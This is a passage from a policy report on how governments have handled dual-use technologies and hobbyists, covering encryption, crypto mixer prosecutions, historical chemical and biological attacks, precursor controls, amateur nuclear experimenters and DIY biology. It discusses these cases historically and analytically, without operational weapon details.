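Encryption can help someone planning mass murder avoid being caught, but it cannot kill anyone. In the formula for expected attacks, it mainly raises the chance that nobody stops an attempt, which limits how much harm it can add. If that chance is 40%, as in the earlier example, even perfect secrecy could raise it only to 100%, which would multiply expected attacks by 2.5. A technology that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10% would multiply expected attacks by ten.

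The real effect of encryption is probably much smaller than 2.5 times, because relatives, informants and undercover officers can expose a plot without intercepting messages. Encryption also protects hospitals, banks and power companies from attackers. Still, the agencies had reason to worry. In 1995 police in Manila seized a laptop belonging to Ramzi Yousef, who was planning to blow up about a dozen airliners, and some of its files were encrypted.

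The cryptographers had no catastrophic capability, so their record offers limited guidance on technologies that might provide one. The failure to contain PGP is good evidence about whether governments can recall a file, but not about whether it would be worth trying if the file could help someone kill thousands of people.

### Prosecuting the makers of mixers

Recent American prosecutions have concerned software that hides payments. Most cryptocurrency transactions are public, so anyone can follow coins from one address to another. A mixer breaks the trail by pooling many users' coins. Some people use mixers to keep their salary or donations private, and thieves use them to launder what they steal.

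Tornado Cash ran as a set of programs on the Ethereum network, and from 2020 its creators could no longer change the core programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody controls are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

Prosecutors continued their case against Roman Storm, one of the three founders, and on 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, money laundering and sanctions violations, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). The government said in the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) that Storm knew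 the service was moving more than $1 billion in criminal money, including hundreds of millions stolen by North Korean hackers, and that the founders cashed out more than $12 million. Storm's defenders answered that he never held users' money and could not have stopped a transfer.

The evidence against Samourai Wallet was harder to dismiss. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran the Bitcoin mixer, which earned more than $6 million in fees. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports that Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and that Hill recommended the service on a criminal forum to someone wanting to clean "dirty BTC". Both pleaded guilty. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000.

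In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older cryptocurrency mixer called Bitcoin Fog, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported.

Unlike Zimmermann, who gave away a program and earned nothing when strangers used it, the mixers' operators took money from a continuing service and, according to the government's evidence, knew who some of their customers were. A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. Storm's case still worries programmers, because it is unclear how much someone must do beyond publishing code before he is running a business. North Korea's involvement also links this case to catastrophic weapons more closely than PGP ever was, since the country uses stolen cryptocurrency to help pay for its nuclear programme.

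### Britain's demands on Apple

In early 2025 Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys to most of a user's iCloud storage on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even when served with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers that February.

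American officials objected, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued another limited to British users. In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple had gone back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, to challenge the new notice.

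The government had refused to confirm that a notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. It reasoned that official confirmation would add little to what hostile readers already knew from the press, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The judges kept the notice's contents secret and have not decided whether it is lawful. The parties aim to have that question heard in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, new British users cannot turn the feature on, and existing users will have to turn it off by a date Apple has not announced.

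A British government spokesperson said the secret encryption notice served on Apple "simply requires" the company to maintain its ability to help police catch criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple says it has never built a backdoor into its products and never will.

Like the old export controls, the notice works through a company that millions of people rely on, and does not affect amateurs who write or download their own encryption software. A careful criminal in Britain can still encrypt his files with a descendant of PGP before storing them. But technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they learned that police had access to one. If they are right, the notice will help catch a fair number of careless offenders but few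 committed ones.

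## Who has attempted mass-casualty attacks, and whether they came from hobbyist scenes, 1984 to 2018

The rocket builders, nuclear writers and cryptographers could not have caused a catastrophe, so how governments treated them offers little evidence about how to prevent one. This section looks at people outside governments who did seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at where they got their skills. If many came from hobbyist scenes, closing those scenes might have stopped some attacks. The published record is patchy, but it shows little sign that many did.

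### Cases and deaths

Nobody tried to list every publicly known case of bioterrorism until 1995. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) then searched for all twentieth-century cases in which somebody used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. By 2001 he had researched about 270 allegations. He could confirm 27 of the 54 terrorist cases and 56 of the 82 criminal ones. In another 113 cases he could not tell what kind of perpetrator was responsible, and most of those he confirmed were anthrax hoaxes. He found many people who wanted to kill on a large scale, but they lacked the ability.

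START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a newer database that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including plots that never led to an attack. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, which killed at least 546 people, fewer than a fifth as many as the hijackers killed on 11 September 2001. More than four-fifths used chemicals. Only 28 were biological, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. The last radiological attack was in 2009, and an earlier START dataset, described in START's *Database Spotlight*, lists only 45 radiological and nuclear perpetrators.

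At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Insurgents often have more money and safer places to work than terrorist cells, and they have little in common with hobbyist clubs.

Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) found in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* that more than 90% of perpetrators caused fewer than five deaths. Cults carried out the two deadliest incidents, and many of the victims were the cults' own members.

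### Training and access

START also keeps a database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use these weapons, some as early as 1932. According to Binder, public sources give the education of only 148 of them. Of those, 105 (71%) had at least some university education, and 54 had done some postgraduate study. Medicine and pharmacy were the most common fields. Ackerman and colleagues had found almost the same share, 73% of 74 people, but the newer database includes their data, so the two results are not independent.

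Both percentages are probably too high, because a reporter is more likely to mention a suspect's chemistry degree than the lack of one. If none of the other 393 people went to university, the true share is 19%. Binder concludes that violent groups and individuals generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

Attackers don't need much skill to kill a few people. Twelve people in the database each killed five or more while acting alone, and together they killed 203. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Maryland Today reported that a comparison of American extremists with people in the START data found no evidence that education influenced whether an extremist sought a chemical or biological weapon.

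Binder describes sophisticated biological work as extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders, people whose jobs give them access to materials, equipment or premises. Insiders have also been involved in cruder attacks. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii used a chemical from one of its own legitimate businesses in five attacks on nightclubs.

Neither study reports how many perpetrators had a relevant hobby, so nobody can calculate a percentage. A hobbyist would most likely be among the 184 people who acted alone. But 136 of those had criminal motives, and the motives Binder describes, such as punishing an employer or a business rival, have no obvious connection with a hobby.

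### A commune with its own clinic

In September and October 1984, 751 people fell ill with salmonella, none fatally, after eating at restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune nearby, had contaminated the food. They hoped to keep other residents at home during the November county election so that their own candidates would win.

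Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary, led the plot. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the commune's medical services, had the necessary training and a licensed clinical laboratory. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later Rajneesh fell out with Sheela and publicly accused her, and investigators found the strain of bacteria used in the attack in the commune's laboratory. Both women pleaded guilty and served less than three years. According to Carus, the first official account of the attack appeared only in 1997.

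No hobbyist scene was involved, and a ban on amateur biology would not have affected the nurse, who had a lawful laboratory. The case also shows how easily a biological attack can be mistaken for a natural outbreak. Without the quarrel, this one might never have been recorded as an attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, made the most ambitious attempt at a mass-casualty attack by any private group. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, drew thousands of followers, including science graduates from leading universities. The cult was rich and ran companies that could buy equipment without attracting attention. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, led its chemical work. Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses as a graduate student, led its biological work.

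On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). The group's biological weapons programme failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of its chemical and biological weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed former members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

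Danzig thought chemistry suited terrorists better than biology because an appropriately trained chemist could follow a recipe. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying of biology, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The Livermore physicists had not needed this tacit knowledge to design a bomb on paper, but Aum had to produce working weapons, and its money and university graduates were not enough to do that in biology.

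Police had several chances to stop the cult. In June 1994 it attacked the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police searched the home of Yoshiyuki Kono, a local salesman who had called for help when his wife collapsed, and found chemicals. They treated him as the main suspect for months, but he had nothing to do with the attack. Meanwhile, neighbours of an Aum compound complained about strange smells, and soil tests found chemical traces. The police were cautious about investigating a registered religion. They finally planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but Aum attacked the underground two days earlier. American intelligence officials had missed the cult entirely, which Carus attributes to tunnel vision.

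Aum recruited from universities and taught its staff in secret, so suppressing Japanese hobbyists would have achieved nothing. It might have made things worse, since the Matsumoto police had already lost months suspecting a man because of what he kept at home. Liaison would have helped little, because Aum's members were loyal to Asahara and the cult had killed people who tried to leave.

### The anthrax letters

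In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former government scientist, who was innocent and later received a $5.8 million settlement. It then concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades and had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

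No court tested the case against Ivins. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove that the spores came from his laboratory, but the FBI had also relied on his working hours, e-mails and behaviour. Few investigators have suggested that an amateur made the material.

If the FBI was right, the most serious biological attack in recent American history came from inside the government's defence programme. Ivins already had training, equipment, dangerous organisms and a reason to be in the laboratory at night, all of which an amateur would have struggled to get. Measures aimed at the public would not have stopped him, but checks on staff might have. A panel of psychiatrists later concluded that his medical history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

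After the attacks, the government tightened controls on laboratories, and police became much more suspicious of people doing biology at home. The government also spent tens of billions of dollars on biological defence. That spending may well have been worthwhile, since natural epidemics are also a danger, but it gave more scientists access to dangerous organisms and so increased the number of insiders who could misuse them.

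### A flat in Cologne

On 12 June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a 29-year-old Tunisian, at his flat in Cologne. He had made ricin, a toxin, and was planning an attack with his German wife, Yasmin H. He had no known scientific training, but he was in contact online with Islamic State supporters. A foreign intelligence service had noticed suspicious online purchases and warned the German authorities. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife to eight.

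This case is the closest of the four to amateur science, since an untrained man worked at home from information he found online. But he belonged to no club and did not share his results, so closing community laboratories or science clubs would not have affected him. Monitoring of purchases did affect him, though a more careful buyer might have escaped attention.

He might have killed people, but he was far from being able to cause a catastrophe. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, and nobody has shown that he could have delivered it to many people. Ackerman and colleagues cite research finding that online information about such weapons is often inaccurate or incomplete.

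### What a run of failures can prove

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), prominent Americans predicted after the Tokyo attack that a mass-casualty attack with such weapons would occur within five or ten years. They were wrong about the timing. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* describes a crude, small attack as likely and a sophisticated attack with mass deaths as unlikely. That is a reasonable reading of past cases, but they are too few to justify much confidence about the future.

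None of the 28 biological attacks in the START database killed thousands of people. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is about 5% (0.9^28), so the true figure is probably lower than 10%. But if each had a 2% chance, which would still be alarming, the chance that none would is 57%.

The calculation also treats the attacks as equally serious, which they were not. Deliberate food poisonings provide almost no evidence about whether a rich, patient organisation could start an epidemic. Only a few such organisations have tried, and Aum is the only one researchers have studied in detail. Aum may have failed partly because of bad luck or the particular people it recruited.

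The known cases are also biased in ways that are hard to correct. Successful attacks may look like natural outbreaks, as the one in Oregon did for a year, and governments keep some failed plots secret. Carus called bioterrorism a "low probability, potentially high consequence event", and criticised people who dismissed it because it had killed so few. The tools will also improve. In 2014 Ackerman and colleagues thought that engineering more dangerous microbes was far beyond any terrorist group, but that new technology might change this in the near future. If a technology replaced scarce skill, as AI might, past failures would be less reassuring.

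This is a good argument against complacency about attackers, but it gives little support for suppressing hobbyists, because it does not imply that the next successful attacker will come from a hobbyist scene. If skill remains the main obstacle, the people closest to overcoming it still work in universities, companies and government laboratories. If skill stops mattering, attackers will have even less need to join a club to learn.

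### The 1995 action against drug ingredients

The Cologne plotter was caught because of what he bought, so controls on materials look more promising than controls on clubs. The best measurements of how well such controls work come from the illegal drug trade. Methamphetamine makers depend on ingredients called precursors, which take a large industrial plant to produce. In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had apparently been providing more than half of the precursors used to make the drug nationwide.

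*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after this action, mainly in California. The comparison was a useful test because supply fell suddenly, for a reason unrelated to demand.

| Measure | Change after the action | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
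| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |

Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

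Other data mostly support a real but short-lived effect. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had already checked an earlier study of the same action against national figures. Emergency-department reports involving methamphetamine fell by 31% in the following year, while reports involving other drugs rose by 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But national estimates of new users did not fall, and a national price series did not rise in 1995, though it may have missed a spike that lasted only a few months and was strongest in the west.

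Reuter and Caulkins also argued that the total benefit depends on how long an effect lasts as well as its initial size. If hospital admissions fall by 50% and then recover in a straight line over 18 months, the action prevents about four and a half months' worth of admissions, or only 7.5% of five years' admissions. The costs to lawful users and companies may continue long after the benefit has gone, and nobody had measured them.

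The market recovered because producers adapted. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Pollack blamed the recovery on the many ways suppliers could find new manufacturing processes. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) report in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that producers responded to each new federal rule by switching to ingredients that were still unregulated. By the early 2000s, many were buying over-the-counter medicines as ingredients.

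Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of those medicines. Most limited how much a customer could buy and required identification, and 24 made shops keep a register of buyers, similar to an option the National Academies later described for bomb-making chemicals. The laws took effect at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states with and without them. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, and that small laboratories declined the most. Methamphetamine consumption and price did not change noticeably, apparently because more of the drug came from Mexico and other states. Having fewer home laboratories was still a benefit, because they can catch fire and leave toxic waste.

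### Drug makers, hobbyists and attackers

Controls on materials should shrink a hobby for longer than they shrink a drug market, because a hobbyist who cannot get a chemical can take up another pastime, while a drug producer who stops work loses his income. But, as with a ban, most of the hobbyists who give up will be harmless.

A lone attacker may be as determined as a drug producer, even with no income at stake, but he is less able to adapt. When one producer finds a substitute, others copy it, and sales to thousands of customers fund the search. An attacker usually has to find his own substitute, and each new purchase or enquiry is another chance for someone to notice him. He also cannot count on foreign suppliers to deliver the finished product. Controls on materials should therefore work better against lone attackers than they did against methamphetamine. A rich organisation such as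 Aum, with its own companies and chemists, could probably adapt about as well as a drug producer.

An attacker needs to succeed only once, which gives him one advantage over both. A drug producer needs a steady supply, but an attacker can wait until controls weaken or buy what he needs slowly.

A plotter can also switch to another weapon. Binder found 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons such as bombs. He raises the possibility that governments might sometimes do better not to push plotters away from chemical or biological weapons, because a bomb plot may be more likely to succeed. That could be right when police are watching an incompetent poisoner, but it would be a bad rule for anyone with real skill, since a bomb cannot start an epidemic.

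## Home nuclear experimenters and element collectors, 1994 to 2025

Charles Hansen, whose letter ended the *Progressive* case, could study nuclear weapons by collecting documents. Three later amateurs wanted radioactive material itself, which governments control far more tightly than documents or rocket fuel. David Hahn in Michigan and Richard Handl in Sweden tried to build reactors at home, and Emmanuel Lidden in Sydney collected chemical elements. All three seem to have worked alone, so they were at most loosely connected to other hobbyists.

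### A potting shed in Michigan

Hahn earned a Boy Scout merit badge in atomic energy at 14. By 17 he was trying to build a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the potting shed behind his mother's house. He got some of his material under false names and once posed as a professor. According to Snopes, a fact-checking website, he never achieved the self-sustaining reaction that a working reactor needs. By his own account, he began taking the device apart when his Geiger counter picked up radiation five doors away.

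The authorities found out about Hahn by accident on 31 August 1994, when police answering a complaint that someone was stealing tyres found him and searched his car. He warned them that a locked toolbox in the boot was radioactive, and the police feared it was an atomic bomb. The discovery triggered the federal plan for radiological emergencies. State officials soon telephoned the FBI, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear material.

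Officials judged the shed contaminated enough to need a federal clean-up. Over three days in June 1995, workers in protective suits cut it up and sent the remains to a radioactive waste site in Utah in 39 sealed barrels. The clean-up cost about $60,000 but missed the most radioactive material, which Hahn's mother had removed before the searches because she was afraid of losing her home.

Prosecutors do not seem to have charged Hahn over the shed. He joined the Navy and later the Marines. In 2007 the FBI investigated claims that he was keeping radioactive material in his flat, and the same year he got into trouble for stealing household devices that contain traces of it. He told the agents that he had paranoid schizophrenia and radiation poisoning. He died of alcohol poisoning in 2016, aged 39. Doctors who had examined him regularly had found no lasting harm from radiation. His interest in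 radioactive material apparently continued after the clean-up of the shed, and he needed medical help more than policing.

### A letter to the Swedish regulator

Handl, who was 31, worked openly. In May 2011 he started an English-language blog about building a reactor in his kitchen in Ängelholm, a small coastal town. He told reporters he wanted to see whether it was possible to split atoms at home. The Register (2011) put his spending at less than $1,000. On the blog he described a small meltdown on his stove, according to TheJournal.ie's *Swedish man arrested over attempts to split atoms at home* (2011).

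The authorities did not notice the blog. They learned of the project only when Handl wrote to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority to ask whether it was legal, according to The Local's *Swede held for building nuclear reactor in his kitchen* (2011). The authority replied that it would send someone to check the radiation levels, and its staff arrived with the police. The police arrested him for unauthorised possession of nuclear material, questioned him and released him. Handl said that they had found no dangerous level of radiation in the flat, and that he would stick to theory in future.

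The authority could hardly have ignored him, since even a small meltdown on a stove might have contaminated other people's homes. But the police may not have been necessary, because a man who writes to ask whether he is breaking the law will probably hand over his material to an inspector. The arrest also gave anyone who read about it a reason not to ask the authority whether their own experiments were legal.

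### A parcel in Sydney

Lidden wanted a sample of every element in the periodic table. Between December 2022 and May 2023 he imported a small quantity of plutonium and several other radioactive substances. He ordered them from an American science website and had them sent to his parents' flat. Border officials stopped a package in May 2023 and opened an investigation in July. On 17 August they searched the flat in a large operation with police, firefighters and paramedics.

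He pleaded guilty, and on 11 April 2025 became the first person sentenced under Australia's Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987. The nuclear offences carried up to ten years in prison. Australian Border Force's *Warning to consumers to check import regulations* (2025), a joint statement with two nuclear agencies, reports that the court made a non-conviction order with good behaviour bonds of 18 and 24 months. Yet *Sydney man sentenced for importing nuclear material without permit*, from one of those agencies, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, calls the case the first conviction under the Act.

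The agencies presented the case as a necessary warning. A Border Force superintendent called the investigation "extremely complex and sensitive" and said his agency would protect the country whether an importer meant harm or misunderstood the rules. ASNO's head, Geoffrey Shaw, said that treaties require Australia to track nuclear material, and that people can import such material if they get a permit first. The joint statement described dangerous imports in general as a risk to national security but did not say that Lidden's samples had endangered anyone.

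Lidden's lawyer, John Sutton, called the response a ridiculous over-reaction. Bolza, in *'Ridiculous' probe into science fan's plutonium import*, quotes him as saying of the samples, "We could eat (them) and we'd still be perfectly fine". Sutton also told the court that Border Force had seized some of the material earlier and then returned it, so Lidden may have thought such small amounts were allowed. The parcels carried Lidden's real name and address. Bannister, in *'Naive' science fan faces jail for plutonium import*, reports that prosecutors replied that Lidden was more than a simple collector, and that collectors who seek illegal material create a market that might not otherwise exist. Judge Leonie Flannery found that he had mental health issues and no malicious intent.

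Sutton was largely right about the scale of the response. If officials had thought the flat was dangerous, they would not have waited three months after stopping the parcel to search it. They did need time to look into the earlier imports, but that justified a careful investigation rather than a sudden emergency response. His remark about eating the samples was less convincing, because plutonium is most dangerous when its dust is inhaled.

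Lidden's sentence was light, but the case ended his career as a trainee train driver. Against Sutton's advice, he told his employer about the investigation before he was charged. The employer dismissed him, and Sutton said the reason was a lack of honesty and transparency. Lidden was working in a fast-food restaurant when he was sentenced.

### Exempt samples and controlled material

It is often legal to own something radioactive. Two sets of rules apply, and they have different purposes.

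Radiation-protection rules are based on dose, the amount of radiation a person receives. Regulators estimate the dose a small sample could give its owner and neighbours, and exempt the sample from licensing if the risk is negligible. The United States exempts small amounts of many radioactive substances on this basis, and many other countries have similar exemptions. A collector can therefore own quite a few radioactive items without a licence.

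Safeguards rules aim to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so they can cover a sample even if its radiation is harmless. They are strictest for plutonium and enriched uranium, the fissile materials needed for a bomb. ASNO's *Annual Report 2023–24* explains that the 1987 Act carries out Australia's duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. ASNO regulates about 300 permit holders, including some who handle chemicals relevant to weapons. In return, Australia receives a finding from the IAEA that all its nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities". Even a small amount of undeclared material undermines that finding. Britain also controls imports of certain nuclear materials. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice to Importers 2955* (2025) replaced the earlier licensing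 arrangements in April 2025.

These rules apply regardless of who wants the material, partly because small amounts add up. If a bomb needed 10,000 units and the law let anyone buy one unit, a patient buyer with enough helpers or false names could legally collect enough for a bomb. Thieves could also steal the material from a harmless owner, whose flat is much easier to break into than a guarded store. A rule that covers everyone also doesn't depend on officials correctly judging who is harmless, which investigators got badly wrong in the Matsumoto and anthrax cases.

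Shaw's point about permits is fair in principle, but he did not say whether ASNO would grant one to a collector who wanted to display plutonium. If it would not, the permit system is effectively a ban for collectors. A ban is reasonable for fissile material because collectors lose very little.

### Hobby fusion

The best-organised amateur nuclear scene uses no fissile material. Since the late 1990s hobbyists, many of them American, have built fusors, small devices that use high voltage to make some hydrogen nuclei fuse. A fusor uses far more power than it releases and cannot explode like a bomb or melt down like a reactor, but it can electrocute its builder, and it gives off X-rays and neutrons. Members of Fusor.net, the main online forum, publish advice on these dangers. They encourage beginners to start with a simpler device that produces no fusion, and they expect measurements from anyone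 who claims to have achieved fusion.

American regulators treat fusors more like X-ray machines than reactors. States generally require owners to register equipment that produces radiation, although a state may not know about a machine in a garage unless the owner reports it. In April 2023 the NRC decided to regulate commercial fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-products, which are much less strict than its rules for reactors.

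Some hobbyists have received official encouragement. Taylor Wilson, who as a boy had read a book about Hahn, achieved fusion in 2008, at 14, and later showed his work to President Obama at a White House science fair. Wilson had much the same enthusiasm as Hahn, but he worked in a laboratory supervised by physicists at the University of Nevada, Reno, while Hahn worked unsupervised in a shed.

### The dealer in Massachusetts

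Jacob Miller, who had a conviction for possessing explosive devices, sold samples to element collectors from his home in western Massachusetts. In 2014, while he was still on probation, state radiation officials ordered him to stop selling radioactive material on eBay. He said he had stopped, but in 2017 he opened his own online shop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Indicted for Illegally Possessing Ammunition and Explosives* (2025).

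The Moscow Times' *В США начали судить американца, который торговал купленным в России плутонием* (2026) reported that Miller sold plutonium to at least 67 customers in the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland between late 2020 and March 2025. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026) announced his guilty plea, which also covered explosives, ammunition and other offences. A judge will sentence him in January 2027. Lidden had also bought from an American website, but no published source identifies it as Miller's.

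The 2014 order pushed his business from a large marketplace, whose staff could have removed his listings, to a website he controlled. He still advertised openly, took electronic payments and kept sales records, so the FBI had leads when it set out to trace his customers.

All of Miller's samples together were nowhere near enough for a bomb, according to John Gilbert, a scientist quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FBI continues to track down plutonium allegedly sold by Hadley man* (2025), though he said the powder would be deadly to breathe in. Before the guilty plea, Gilbert doubted that the material was plutonium. The shop's most harmful product may have been an ordinary poison, a highly toxic element that Miller sold to 71 people. The authorities have accused one of those buyers, a man in Minnesota, of murdering his neighbour, whose body contained a lethal concentration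 of the element.

### The case for a harsher policy

Someone who favours stricter treatment would compare the risk to a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, rather than to a nuclear bomb. A dirty bomb might kill few people directly, but it could close part of a city for years, and damage on that scale could count as a catastrophe. An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 gives some idea of the disruption. Scavengers broke open an abandoned medical radiation source, four people died, and the authorities checked about 112,000 others for contamination.

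Some people do want to use radiation as a weapon. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced to 78 Months For Attempted Possession* describes Bryant Budi, who tried to get radioactive material to kill or injure someone. In September 2025 a judge sentenced Xuanyu Harry Pang, a former US Navy sailor, to 12 years for plotting to attack a naval base and seeking to help Iran bring material for a dirty bomb into the country, according to *Ex-Sailor Sentenced to 12 Years in Terror Plot Targeting Naval Station* (2025). The IAEA's figures for 2024 include three incidents linked to trafficking or malicious intent and 21 in which the authorities could not tell whether a crime had taken place, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *Alarming Trends in Nuclear Material Trafficking Highlight Urgent Security Gaps* (2025). A customs officer cannot tell from a parcel whether the buyer resembles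 Lidden or Budi, which is the argument for investigating every parcel and assuming the worst until officials know more.

This is a good reason to investigate, and a very good reason to stop dealers like Miller, who supplied strangers. It is a weaker reason to treat collectors as suspected terrorists once officials know what they have. The Goiânia source came from a radiotherapy machine and was vastly stronger than a collector's sample. Hospitals and industry hold most sources of that kind, so guarding those would do more to prevent a dirty bomb than raiding collectors' flats.

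### What the three could do, and where they went

None of the three could have caused a catastrophe. Hahn came closest to harming other people, because he could have contaminated his family and neighbours. Even if he had understood reactors perfectly, he could not have built a bomb, because he had no way to get enough fissile material. Controls on that material had ruled out a bomb before any police officer opened his car boot, and they would have done so even for a competent person who wanted to kill thousands.

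The authorities had little trouble finding these men once they had a reason to look. Handl wrote to them, and Lidden had his parcels addressed to himself. Hahn was more secretive, but he told the police what was in the toolbox. This candour helped the authorities, who did little to reward it. These cases are a biased sample, since a careful experimenter who doesn't contact the authorities or attract police attention may never be noticed.

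There is no sign that these cases drove other hobbyists to work in secret, but nobody has counted home experimenters or element collectors, so a modest shift would have gone unnoticed. Handl said he was giving up practical work, while Hahn seems to have returned to it after more than a decade. The fusion hobbyists had less reason to hide, because they could pursue their interest legally and ask experienced people for advice without expecting the police to visit.

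## Home biology, from prosecution to liaison and licensing, 2004 to 2026

Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo in New York, kept bacteria at home for his artwork. When his wife died there of heart failure in 2004, the government investigated whether he was a terrorist because of the bacteria, as Beebe and Herbeck (2008) recount in *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*. This was less than three years after the anthrax letters, so officials had good reason to find out what he was growing.

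Kurtz had planned to use the harmless bacteria in an exhibition about biotechnology with Critical Art Ensemble, a group he had co-founded. In June 2004 prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud, not a weapons offence. The charges concerned $256 worth of bacteria he had obtained through Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, according to CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008). Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) points out that the maximum penalty had risen from five years in prison to 20.

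Ferrell was preparing for his second stem cell transplant in seven years when prosecutors indicted him. He had three strokes during the case and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Kurtz refused any deal and demanded a public trial. On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face", meaning that the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if proved. The government did not appeal, according to eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008), a statement from Kurtz's side.

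The investigation was defensible at first. But once officials knew the bacteria were harmless, a prosecution could not protect anyone from them, and it still lasted almost four years.

### DIYbio and the "new FBI"

In 2008, the year Kurtz's case ended, Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio in the Boston area. It gave do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists a website and a mailing list. Community laboratories followed, including Genspace in New York and BioCurious in California, where members share equipment and teach one another.

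The FBI decided to get to know these people. Edward You, a molecular biologist who had become an agent in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, led much of the work and described it in an interview with CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices had at least one coordinator who met local universities, companies and amateur laboratories, so that anyone there who noticed a strange enquiry or a suspicious order would know whom to call. The coordinator would already know what the laboratory did, which should have made another Kurtz case less likely.

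Edward You called this a form of "neighborhood watch" and asked, "Who better to identify threats than the community members themselves?" He told amateurs that outsiders might try to steal their technology or recruit their staff, so they had their own reasons to be alert.

The FBI also worked with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and sponsored iGEM, an annual competition in which thousands of students engineer organisms. Agents told the students about past biological attacks and asked them to watch for suspicious activity. Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?* reports that some teams worked with the FBI to help companies look for security weaknesses.

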